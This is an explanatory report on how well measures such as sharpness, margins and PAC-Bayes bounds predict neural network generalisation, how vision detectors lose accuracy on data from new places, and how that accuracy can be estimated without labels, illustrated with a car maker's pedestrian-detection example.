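Tau and $\Psi$ are both averages, so they can hide cases where a measure fails completely. For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They grouped the networks into environments, each comparing two settings that differ in one respect, such as four blocks of layers against five. For each environment, they trained ten networks per setting from different random starts and formed all 100 pairs with one network from each setting. They computed the share of pairs that a measure ordered wrongly, giving less weight to pairs with nearly equal gaps, and judged each measure by its worst environment.

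Each of the 24 measures ordered every pair wrongly in at least one environment. Most predicted the effect of more training data well, though developers rarely need a formula to predict that. Some norm-based measures, however, rose with more data even as the gap shrank. For changes in depth, many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth went from three blocks to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Changes in width affected the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 environments were left after the researchers removed those dominated by noise.

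A single failure among so many environments is arguably a harsh reason to reject a measure, and Dziugaite and colleagues did find measures that held up in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone. But they were testing explanations of generalisation, where one clear counterexample counts for a lot. A developer also can't tell from the measure which environments it fails in. A team that goes from four blocks to five may be in one of them, and would need labelled test images to find out.

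A competition at the NeurIPS conference tested measures of generalisation on networks that the measures' inventors had not seen. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to submit measures that predict generalisation. Entrants received sets of trained classifiers with their training data and had to rank the networks in each set by generalisation gap. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), one team's account, describes two tasks with visible test errors, two for which entrants saw only their scores, and four harder ones whose final scores stayed secret until the end. The team found that the best measure differed from task to task.

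In *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) describe the entry that came eighth. They tried all 2,187 ways of adding, subtracting or omitting seven simple quantities, and kept the combination that scored highest on the data provided. Trying so many combinations on only a few tasks can turn up one that fits them by luck.

*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), published after the competition, tests the classifiers on artificial images instead of using complexity measures. It trains a second network to produce images that resemble the training set. On tasks that used CIFAR-10 or one common family of networks (VGG), this method beat the top three teams by a large margin.

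Mouton used the competition's networks to test when margins predict generalisation. Large margins often did not correlate strongly with test performance. One possible reason is that the shortest path to the decision boundary can pass through images that no camera would produce. Mouton therefore proposed a constrained margin, measured only along directions that approximate how the training images vary. It generally predicted generalisation better than other margins, and it also outperformed other recent measures on the competition's tasks. The study covers small images and networks of at most 12 layers, and leaves out larger designs because of the computation they require.

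### Changing the sharpness without changing the network's answers

The definition of sharpness is a problem because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its answers. Take a network with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, one training example with $x = 1$ and right answer 1, and squared error as the loss. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ the loss is zero, and raising $w_2$ by 0.1 increases it to 0.01. Now multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10. The network gives the same answer for every input, but raising $w_2$ by 0.1 now increases the loss to 1, a hundred times as much. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, credit Dinh and colleagues with showing in 2017 that such rescaling can make good deep networks arbitrarily sharp, whether sharpness is measured by the trace or by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

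Adaptive sharpness avoids this by scaling each perturbation to the size of its weight. It limits $\sum_i (\epsilon_i / w_i)^2$ instead of $\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$. In the example, raising $w_2$ by 10% increases the loss to 0.01 both before and after the rescaling. The best measure in the table above scales perturbations this way and had a tau of 0.484, compared with 0.400 for a sharpness bound with unscaled perturbations.

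Shoham and colleagues propose a different repair, the soft rank of the Hessian. If the eigenvalues are $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), it is

$$\text{rank}_\lambda(H) = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}$$

A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the soft rank, and a direction with curvature far below it adds almost 0. With eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the soft rank is 2.08. If the first eigenvalue rises to 1,000, the trace rises from about 11 to about 1,001, but the soft rank stays at 2.08. Shoham and colleagues also point out that weight decay weakens the original objection, because rescaling changes the penalty even though it doesn't change the network's outputs.

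Neither repair proves that flat networks generalise better. Shoham and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which sharper networks, those with a higher largest eigenvalue, sometimes had smaller gaps.

Distribution shift is a further difficulty because all these measures depend only on the network and its training data. A detector's sharpness, for example, is the same whichever city the car is sold in. Sharpness might show that one detector copes better with unfamiliar places in general, but it cannot show how many more pedestrians that detector will miss in a particular unfamiliar city.

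### A certificate for sharpness

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, propose a measure whose value a supplier could prove to a customer. It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. They apply a few SAM steps, for example five, to the finished network, each on a fresh batch of 8 or 16 training images. At each step they record the squared sharpness divided by the loss on that batch. Directional sharpness is the standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios. The ratios should stay steady if the network is in a wide flat region, but vary more if the region is narrow, because the steps should soon move the network somewhere steeper.

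On 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness correlated with the gap in loss with a tau of about 0.70, compared with 0.58 for adaptive worst-case sharpness. It took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to compute, compared with 210 seconds for the older measure. Two of the four training methods were SAM and a variant of it, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between networks trained with SAM and the rest. $\Psi$, which limits such effects, was also close to 0.7.

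Tan and colleagues also paired sound networks with faulty ones that had the same observed accuracy. One faulty network had learned from images in which a coloured square often indicated the label. Its directional sharpness was about 12 times that of its sound counterpart, while their ordinary adaptive sharpness differed by only 4%. However, Tan and colleagues computed both measures on training images without the squares. An auditor who has only the images with squares might not see such a clear difference.

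The certificate is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a supplier prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Here, the supplier proves that the network's directional sharpness, computed on a fixed set of training data, is below a public threshold. Tan and colleagues estimate that this would take about 89 minutes for a medium-sized network, whereas proving the whole training run would take more than 13 years. They state that the proof verifies the value of the measure, not its link to the generalisation gap. A customer can therefore be certain that the sharpness is below the threshold but still not know what miss rate to expect.

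### Why a good ranking does not settle a limit

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the networks, so even a perfect ranking cannot show whether any of them meets the 5% limit. If the gaps of detectors A to D all doubled, tau would still be 0.33.

Ranking networks by their generalisation gap may not rank them by quality. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) notes that the networks in the competition had all reached nearly zero training loss, which makes ranking by gap practically the same as ranking by test accuracy. A pedestrian detector that still misses people in its own training images does not meet that condition.

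Dziugaite and colleagues tried to predict the size of the gap by fitting a straight line from each measure to the gap, choosing the line that minimised the worst error over 1,000 settings. Many measures did better than a constant guess, so they carry some information about the size. But the researchers used the true gaps to fit the lines, so a maker would first have to measure such gaps on its own detectors.

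The soft rank comes closer to giving an absolute number. Shoham and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for a large number of training examples $n$, the expected gap in loss is the soft rank divided by $n$. The main condition is that the network is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. For other networks, the formula needs an extra factor that compares errors with stated uncertainty. An overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training data, so the factor looks close to zero there, but it can be very large on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. Shoham and colleagues conclude that this factor cannot be calculated from training data alone.

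Tan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for their certificate with a small group of networks of known quality from the same family of tasks. Two of their networks show why the raw number is not enough. One had a directional sharpness of 1.1 and a gap in loss of 0.205, and the other had a sharpness of 5.7 and a gap of 0.273. The second network's sharpness was about five times as high, but its gap was only a third larger, which could not have been known without measuring the gaps.

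The braking system's maker could still use such a measure as a warning. If two detectors miss the same share of pedestrians in testing but one has ten times the directional sharpness of the other, the maker has a reason to check the training images for wrong labels or misleading cues. Low sharpness in the other detector would not show that it misses at most 5% of pedestrians on the road.

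## How much do perception networks lose on data from elsewhere?

The most direct way to measure how well a network works in a new place is to test it on labelled images from there. Researchers often use a cheaper version, the cross-dataset test, in which they train a network on one public dataset and test it on another. Networks lose anywhere from a few percentage points to most of their score. Those that do better on the old data usually do better on the new data too, often so regularly that the new score can be predicted from the old one, but in some cases they do worse.

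### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that should have differed little from the originals. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. At least ten online workers judged whether each photograph showed a given class, and the share who said it did was its selection frequency. The researchers then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

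Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point. Repeated use of the old test sets is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning networks to score well on them, but if that had caused the drop, the latest networks should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each extra point on an old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

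Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Average accuracy on the matched set was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they instead chose the ten candidates per class with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain how new images could be harder than the originals even when their selection frequencies matched. Ten workers give a noisy estimate of how clear an image is. Because the original test images had already been filtered and the new candidates were a mixed pool, a new image that nine out of ten workers selected was more likely to have scored that high by chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was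 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 70% of the 11.7-point drop to how the images were chosen, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

### Predicting the new accuracy from the old one

Although accuracy fell, the networks' ranking hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on data like its training set. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

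| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, no pretraining | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

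The line is straightest on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $a$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The prediction is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ come from networks that someone has already tested on both datasets.

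The results of Recht and colleagues allow a quick check. The accuracy of one of their networks fell from 78.3% on the old test set to 67.0% on the new one, and that of a much older method fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. The line through these two points has $u = 0.98$ and $v = -0.33$. For AlexNet, which scored 56.5% on the old set, the line predicts about 43% on the new one, and the measured accuracy was 44%. For the best network, it predicts about 73%, and the measured accuracy was 72%.

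The maker of the braking system could do the same with error rates. Suppose two earlier detectors missed 10% and 5% of pedestrians in the home city and 20% and 12% in a new one. A third detector misses 2% at home. If the line holds, it will miss about 6% in the new city, which is over the 5% limit. A straight line through the plain percentages would give 7.2%, so the choice of scale affects the prediction. A real prediction would need more than two earlier detectors and a margin of error.

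Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every network has a skill $s$, and the network is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On any test set, the probit of a network's accuracy is therefore a linear function of its skill, so the probits for two test sets are linear functions of each other. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all networks. It doesn't give the slope or offset for a new city, which depend on how difficult the images there are.

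Miller and colleagues found that training for longer, changing the network's size or adding more of the same training data usually moved a model along the line rather than above it. More images from the home city would therefore raise the maker's score in the new city, but only by as much as the improved home score predicts.

The method still needs labelled images from the new city to test the earlier detectors. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a similar linear relationship for how often pairs of networks agree, which can be measured without labels.

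### When the line fails or reverses

Medical researchers distinguish internal validation, on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, from external validation, on patients from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues compared the two on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently. The network must detect whether an image contains tumour. Among networks with an internal accuracy of 95%, accuracy at an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A hospital that bought one of these networks based on its internal accuracy would therefore have almost no idea how well it would work there.

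In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relation can even be negative on this dataset. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random starts. For nearly every pretrained network, the versions with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. The internal scores differed only slightly, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers used a training method that produces more varied networks. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

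Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern, which vanished when Teney and colleagues plotted only the networks trained for ten passes and pooled all ten starting networks. They attribute the pattern to features that help in one place and mislead in another, such as a background that appears with one class at home and a different class elsewhere. A developer who stops training when the home validation score peaks may therefore keep a version that performs worse in the new place.

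In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify three conditions that together can reverse the line, so that networks with higher accuracy on similar data have lower accuracy on new data: some training labels are wrong, the network trains until it fits even those, and the images contain features that are irrelevant to the task or only happen to go with a label. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was linked to the label. The line reversed when they added wrong labels and the networks fitted all of them. It stayed positive when the labels were clean, and was positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label.

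Their theory for linear classifiers shows how this can happen. To memorise wrong labels, a classifier gives small weights to many irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can push many of the features in a harmful direction at once. Suppose a correct answer has a score of 1 and flips if the score falls below 0. If 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.02 and the new place lowers each feature by 1, the score falls by 2 and the answer flips. With 20 such features, the score would fall by only 0.4. In a simulation, larger datasets with the same share of wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

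Detectors can learn misleading features too. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which the colour of buses and trucks was linked to their class. Raising the strength of the link from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy for trucks by 4.2%, but reduced their mean average precision on an unbiased test set by 21%.

### Cars and pedestrians in other countries

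In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five driving datasets and tested them on the others. Two of the datasets were KITTI, recorded around one German city in daylight and clear weather, and Waymo, recorded in three American cities. A detection counted only if its three-dimensional IoU with the true box was above 0.7. For nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo, the detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on Waymo. For such cars in KITTI, the detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 13.1%, compared with 82.5% for the one trained on KITTI.

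Most of the loss came from wrongly sized boxes. American cars are larger, but the detector trained in Germany still drew boxes of roughly German size. Suppose it centres a box correctly on a 5-metre car but makes the box 4 metres long and 10% too small in width and height. The IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the car counts as missed. Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true size and left its position and direction alone. This raised the score on Waymo from 11.9% to 77.1%, recovering 89% of the loss, so the detector had found most of the cars. A braking controller that mainly needs the distance to the car ahead would be affected far less than the score was, since in this example the near end of the box is only half a metre out.

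A maker cannot know the size of every car in advance, but it can get averages from sales or registration data. When Wang and colleagues resized the German training cars by the average difference and trained the detector further, it reached 53.3% on Waymo. Further training on ten labelled American scenes gave 70.9%. Simply adding the average difference to each output box gave 16.2%, because the detector had already adjusted its boxes a little.

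*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared eight pedestrian detectors on two camera datasets. Caltech comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles and contains 1,273 different people. CityPersons covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries and contains over 19,000 different people. The table gives the log-average miss rate (in %, lower is better) for five of the detectors.

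| Detector | CityPersons to CityPersons | CityPersons to Caltech | Caltech to Caltech | Caltech to CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |

Each heading gives the training dataset first and the test dataset second. Detectors trained on Caltech, the small Los Angeles dataset, did very badly on the European one, with miss rates of 36% or more. Detectors trained on the European dataset did much better on Caltech, though each did worse there than when it had trained on Caltech itself.

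Scores on the home dataset were also a poor guide to which detector to choose. Among detectors trained on CityPersons, the specialised pedestrian detector ALFNet beat the general-purpose Faster R-CNN on CityPersons but clearly lost to it in Los Angeles, where Cascade R-CNN, another general-purpose detector, did best. Hasan and colleagues blame design choices, such as preset box shapes, that developers had adapted too closely to particular datasets. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), likewise concludes that general-purpose detectors usually transfer better.

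### Drawings, bad weather and artificial noise

A corruption benchmark adds noise, blur, fog or compression to the images in an existing test set. The objects and labels stay the same, so any loss comes from the change to the pixels. COCO-C, for example, applies 15 corruptions to COCO, a standard dataset for detecting 80 classes of everyday objects. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, loses 49.8% of its COCO score on COCO-C.

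Such tests are easy to run, but artificial noise may not resemble anything a camera would produce, and it cannot change an object's shape or pose. The type of noise also affects how well a model's accuracy on the original images predicts its accuracy on the noisy ones. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as real images, it rose to 0.93.

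For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 real images from the web that show COCO's object classes in six forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 across the six forms, a loss of about 56%. It was lowest on the sketches, at 9.8. On the weather images, the only ones relevant to driving, it was 25.1, a loss of about a third.

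Mao and colleagues also fitted a line to 11 older detectors and measured how far other detectors lie above it, which they call effective robustness:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}(f) - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}(f)$$

DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O. The line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O, so DETR's effective robustness is −1.8. It beat Faster R-CNN on both datasets, but its lead on COCO-O was smaller than its COCO score would predict.

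### Have large pretrained models reduced the losses?

The evidence suggests that newer networks lose less, though the improvement is uneven. When Mao and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a newer component for extracting image features, PVTv2-B2, the loss on the weather images fell from 33% to 17%, and the average loss over all six forms fell from 56% to 45%. They also report a "great leap" in robustness from large pretrained models, especially detectors trained on huge collections of images with text.

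Varied training data can help as much as a new design. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large collection of street and surveillance images and then on a dataset from 31 European cities. Its miss rate on Caltech was 2.5%, compared with 6.2% for the same design trained on Caltech itself. On CityPersons its miss rate was 9.7%, compared with 11.2% for the same design trained on CityPersons.

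Pretraining sometimes changes the relation between accuracy on old and new images. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on wildlife photographs followed a different line from networks without pretraining. On satellite images, pretrained networks scored higher on both old and new images but stayed on the same line as the others.

Deciding what counts as new data is also harder for a model trained on much of the web. Its training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so its loss on COCO-O may be small partly because it was trained on similar images. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), which covers detectors that find objects from a text description, also tests them on images whose backgrounds have been replaced. The figures above date from 2020 to 2023, and detectors have changed a great deal since then, so the maker of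 a braking system would have to measure the loss of its own detector.

### What a drop between two datasets mixes together

A drop in score can combine harder images, different labelling rules and a real failure to transfer what the network has learned, so simply subtracting one score from the other is misleading. Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons missed 11.2% of pedestrians on CityPersons and 8.8% on Caltech, but the same design trained on Caltech missed only 6.2% there. Caltech is easier, and this hid a loss of 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with nuScenes, a dataset recorded with a sparser lidar. A detector trained on it scored 73.4% on nuScenes and 78.8% on Waymo in bird's-eye view. In both cases, the better comparison is with a detector trained on data from the new place.

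Different labelling rules can lower a detector's score even if the street and the detector stay the same. In Caltech and CityPersons, every pedestrian's box has a fixed ratio of width to height, while other datasets fit the box to the person. Suppose a detector has learned the fixed ratio and draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall round someone standing upright. If the new annotators draw a box of the same height but only 18 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.45 and the person counts as missed. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem and found that most boxes fitted tightly round the lidar points, which suggests that the cars themselves differed in size.

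Suppose the braking system's detector misses 3% of pedestrians at home and 9% in the new city. After annotators relabel the new images by the home rules, the miss rate is 8%, so labelling accounts for 1 point of the 6-point rise. A detector of the same design trained on images from the new city misses 5% of the same pedestrians. If that detector had enough training data for a fair comparison, about 2 points come from harder scenes (3% to 5%) and about 3 from poor transfer (5% to 8%).

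Before deciding on release, the maker should subtract only the percentage point due to labelling differences. Misses in harder scenes still count, so the figure to compare with the 5% limit is 8%, and the detector fails. The breakdown also shows that training on local images could lower the miss rate to about 5%. The 8% figure is reliable only if the sample represents conditions in the new city. If the collectors filmed mainly at busy junctions, the maker would have to reweight the results by how often each condition occurs there.

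## Can accuracy in a new place be estimated without labels?

A car with a camera can film thousands of street scenes in a day, but labelling them takes far longer. Researchers have tried to estimate a network's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled images. When the new images differ only mildly from the old ones, the best estimates are usually within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. These estimates can be wrong by 10 to 40 points when the network meets new kinds of object or makes mistakes with high confidence.

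The maker has a finished network, labelled validation images from the home city and unlabelled images from the new one (the target domain). Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels are for classifiers, so suppose the braking system includes a classifier that labels each cropped image of a road user as a pedestrian or a cyclist. It gets 90% of the validation images right. For each image, it gives both classes a probability, and the higher one is its confidence.

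The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the two are equal. But most networks are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images, so average confidence usually overestimates accuracy.

### Counting the confident answers

In average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the developer first chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of validation images with a confidence $s(x)$ above it equals the validation accuracy:

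$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) > t\} = \text{Acc}_{\text{home}}$$

The estimate for the new place is the share of its $m$ unlabelled images above the same threshold:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{s(x'_j) > t\}$$

Suppose the maker has 1,000 validation images and the classifier gets 900 right. If 900 of the 1,000 images have confidence above 0.62, then $t$ is 0.62. In the new city, 780 of 1,000 images have confidence above 0.62, so the predicted accuracy is 78%.

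The 100 validation images below the threshold need not be the 100 that the classifier got wrong. For any threshold,

$$\text{Acc} = P(s > t) - P(s > t,\ \text{wrong}) + P(s \leq t,\ \text{right})$$

The choice of $t$ makes confident mistakes as numerous as hesitant right answers at home, so the last two terms cancel there. The estimate is correct in the new city only if they cancel there too. If confident mistakes outnumber hesitant right answers by 100 in the new city, the true accuracy is 68%, but the estimate is still 78%.

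### Falling confidence, disagreement and the mix of classes

Difference of confidences assumes that the classifier is overconfident by the same amount in both places. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, subtract the drop in average confidence (AC) from the home accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{home}} - (\text{AC}_{\text{home}} - \text{AC}_{\text{new}})$$

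If the classifier's average confidence is 95% at home and 86% in the new city, the estimate is 90 − 9 = 81%.

Guillory and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet classifiers and natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave an average error of 23 points. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.2 points, and difference of confidences gave 7.2. The error fell to 5.0 when they used labelled, artificially corrupted images to fit a line predicting the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence.

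They also tried estimating accuracy from the distance between the old and new images in the network's internal features. On new kinds of artificial corruption, one such distance, the Fréchet distance, predicted accuracy as well as difference of confidences did. On natural shifts, it predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did, so a measure's success on artificial blur and noise is weak evidence that it will work on real streets.

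Another signal is how often two networks trained from different random starts disagree. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) notes that on familiar data this rate closely tracks the networks' error. The simplest method therefore uses the disagreement rate on new images as the estimated error, but this misses images on which both networks give the same wrong answer.

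*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses more networks to correct for this. The developer plots how often each pair of networks agrees at home against how often it agrees in the new place. For neural networks, the line through these points often has nearly the same slope and offset as the line for accuracy, so the developer can use it to estimate accuracy in the new place from the known home accuracy. Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 92% of images at home and 80% in the new city, and another pair agrees on 88% and 73%. If a classifier's home accuracy is 90%, the line through these two points on the probit scale gives an estimate of about 76% in the new city. The developer can at least check whether the pairs lie on a line before trusting the estimate, but the paper does not claim that the pattern is universal.

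Confidence optimal transport uses the mix of classes. It assigns a class $a(j)$ to every new image so that the classes are as common as they were among the home labels, and it looks for the cheapest assignment. Assigning an image to a class costs 1 minus the probability that the network gave that class, and the average cost is the predicted error:

$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \min_{a}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - p_{a(j)}(x'_j)\big)$$

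Suppose half of the home images show pedestrians and half show cyclists. In the new city, the classifier labels 80 of 100 images as pedestrians and 20 as cyclists, always with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 90%. Optimal transport restores the even mix by reassigning 30 of the pedestrian images to cyclists. Each reassigned image adds 0.9 to the estimated number of errors, and each of the other 70 adds 0.1. The total is 70 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.9 = 34 errors, so the predicted accuracy is 66%.

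*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that this predicted error is never lower than the error predicted from average confidence. That usually helps, because estimates of error are far more often too low than too high. But if 80% of the road users in the new city really are pedestrians, the classifier may be as accurate as its average confidence suggests, in which case the correction makes the predicted error too high. An earlier paper on the method, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), acknowledges that the method rests mostly on heuristics and observation.

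### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. Unlabelled images show how often each input occurs in the new place, $P'(x)$, but not the right answers, $P'(y \mid x)$. The developer can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the home data, the new images and an assumption about the shift together leave just one possible $P'(y \mid x)$.

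Suppose a classifier labels upright figures as pedestrians and low figures as cyclists. At home, the two classes are equally common, 90% of pedestrians are upright, and 70% of cyclists are low. The classifier is therefore 80% accurate, and 60% of all figures are upright. In the new city, only 42% are upright.

This could be a covariate shift, in which 75% of upright figures are still pedestrians and 87.5% of low figures are still cyclists, as at home. The new accuracy would then be 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.875 = 82%. It could also be a label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Pedestrians must then make up 20% of road users, and the accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled images perfectly, but accuracy rises under the covariate shift and falls under the label shift. If the labelling rules may also change,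 as with the electric scooters, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is possible.

The maker may know enough to choose between such explanations. In this example, a count of cyclists from the city's traffic department would show which one is correct. Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial case in which thresholded confidence estimates accuracy exactly. Their classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading feature, and the estimate stays correct however often the misleading feature indicates the wrong class. But the result depends on how the reliable feature is distributed. If its range shrinks in the new place, the method can overestimate accuracy.

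### What 1,444 networks showed

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods, testing ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Besides the four methods above, it includes a version of optimal transport that applies a threshold to the costs instead of averaging them, and neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether a network gives the same answer after small edits to an image. The remaining four summarise the network's outputs or internal features in a single score.

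For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rho. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a method ranks four detectors correctly except that it swaps the middle two, the squared differences in rank add to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Earlier papers often compared only networks of the same design and reported values above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mixed designs, which is harder but closer to the choice a developer faces.

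| Test data | What is new | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Optimal transport with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.668 |
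| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | −0.825 |
| CheXpert | Only chest X-rays of ill women | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.853 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if rho is above 0.7. Agreement is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, thresholded confidence on 19 and thresholded optimal transport on 18. Most methods do well on CIFAR-10-C, which has the kind of artificial corruption that earlier papers mainly used. None of the ten is effective on iWildCam or TerraInc, which both consist of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and this should concern car makers because their cameras also move to new places.

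How well these methods work also depends on the network. On one dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, thresholded confidence ranked networks better when they had been pretrained without class labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that such networks are less overconfident. Most methods did worse on a larger transformer than on an older convolutional network, but thresholded confidence did not.

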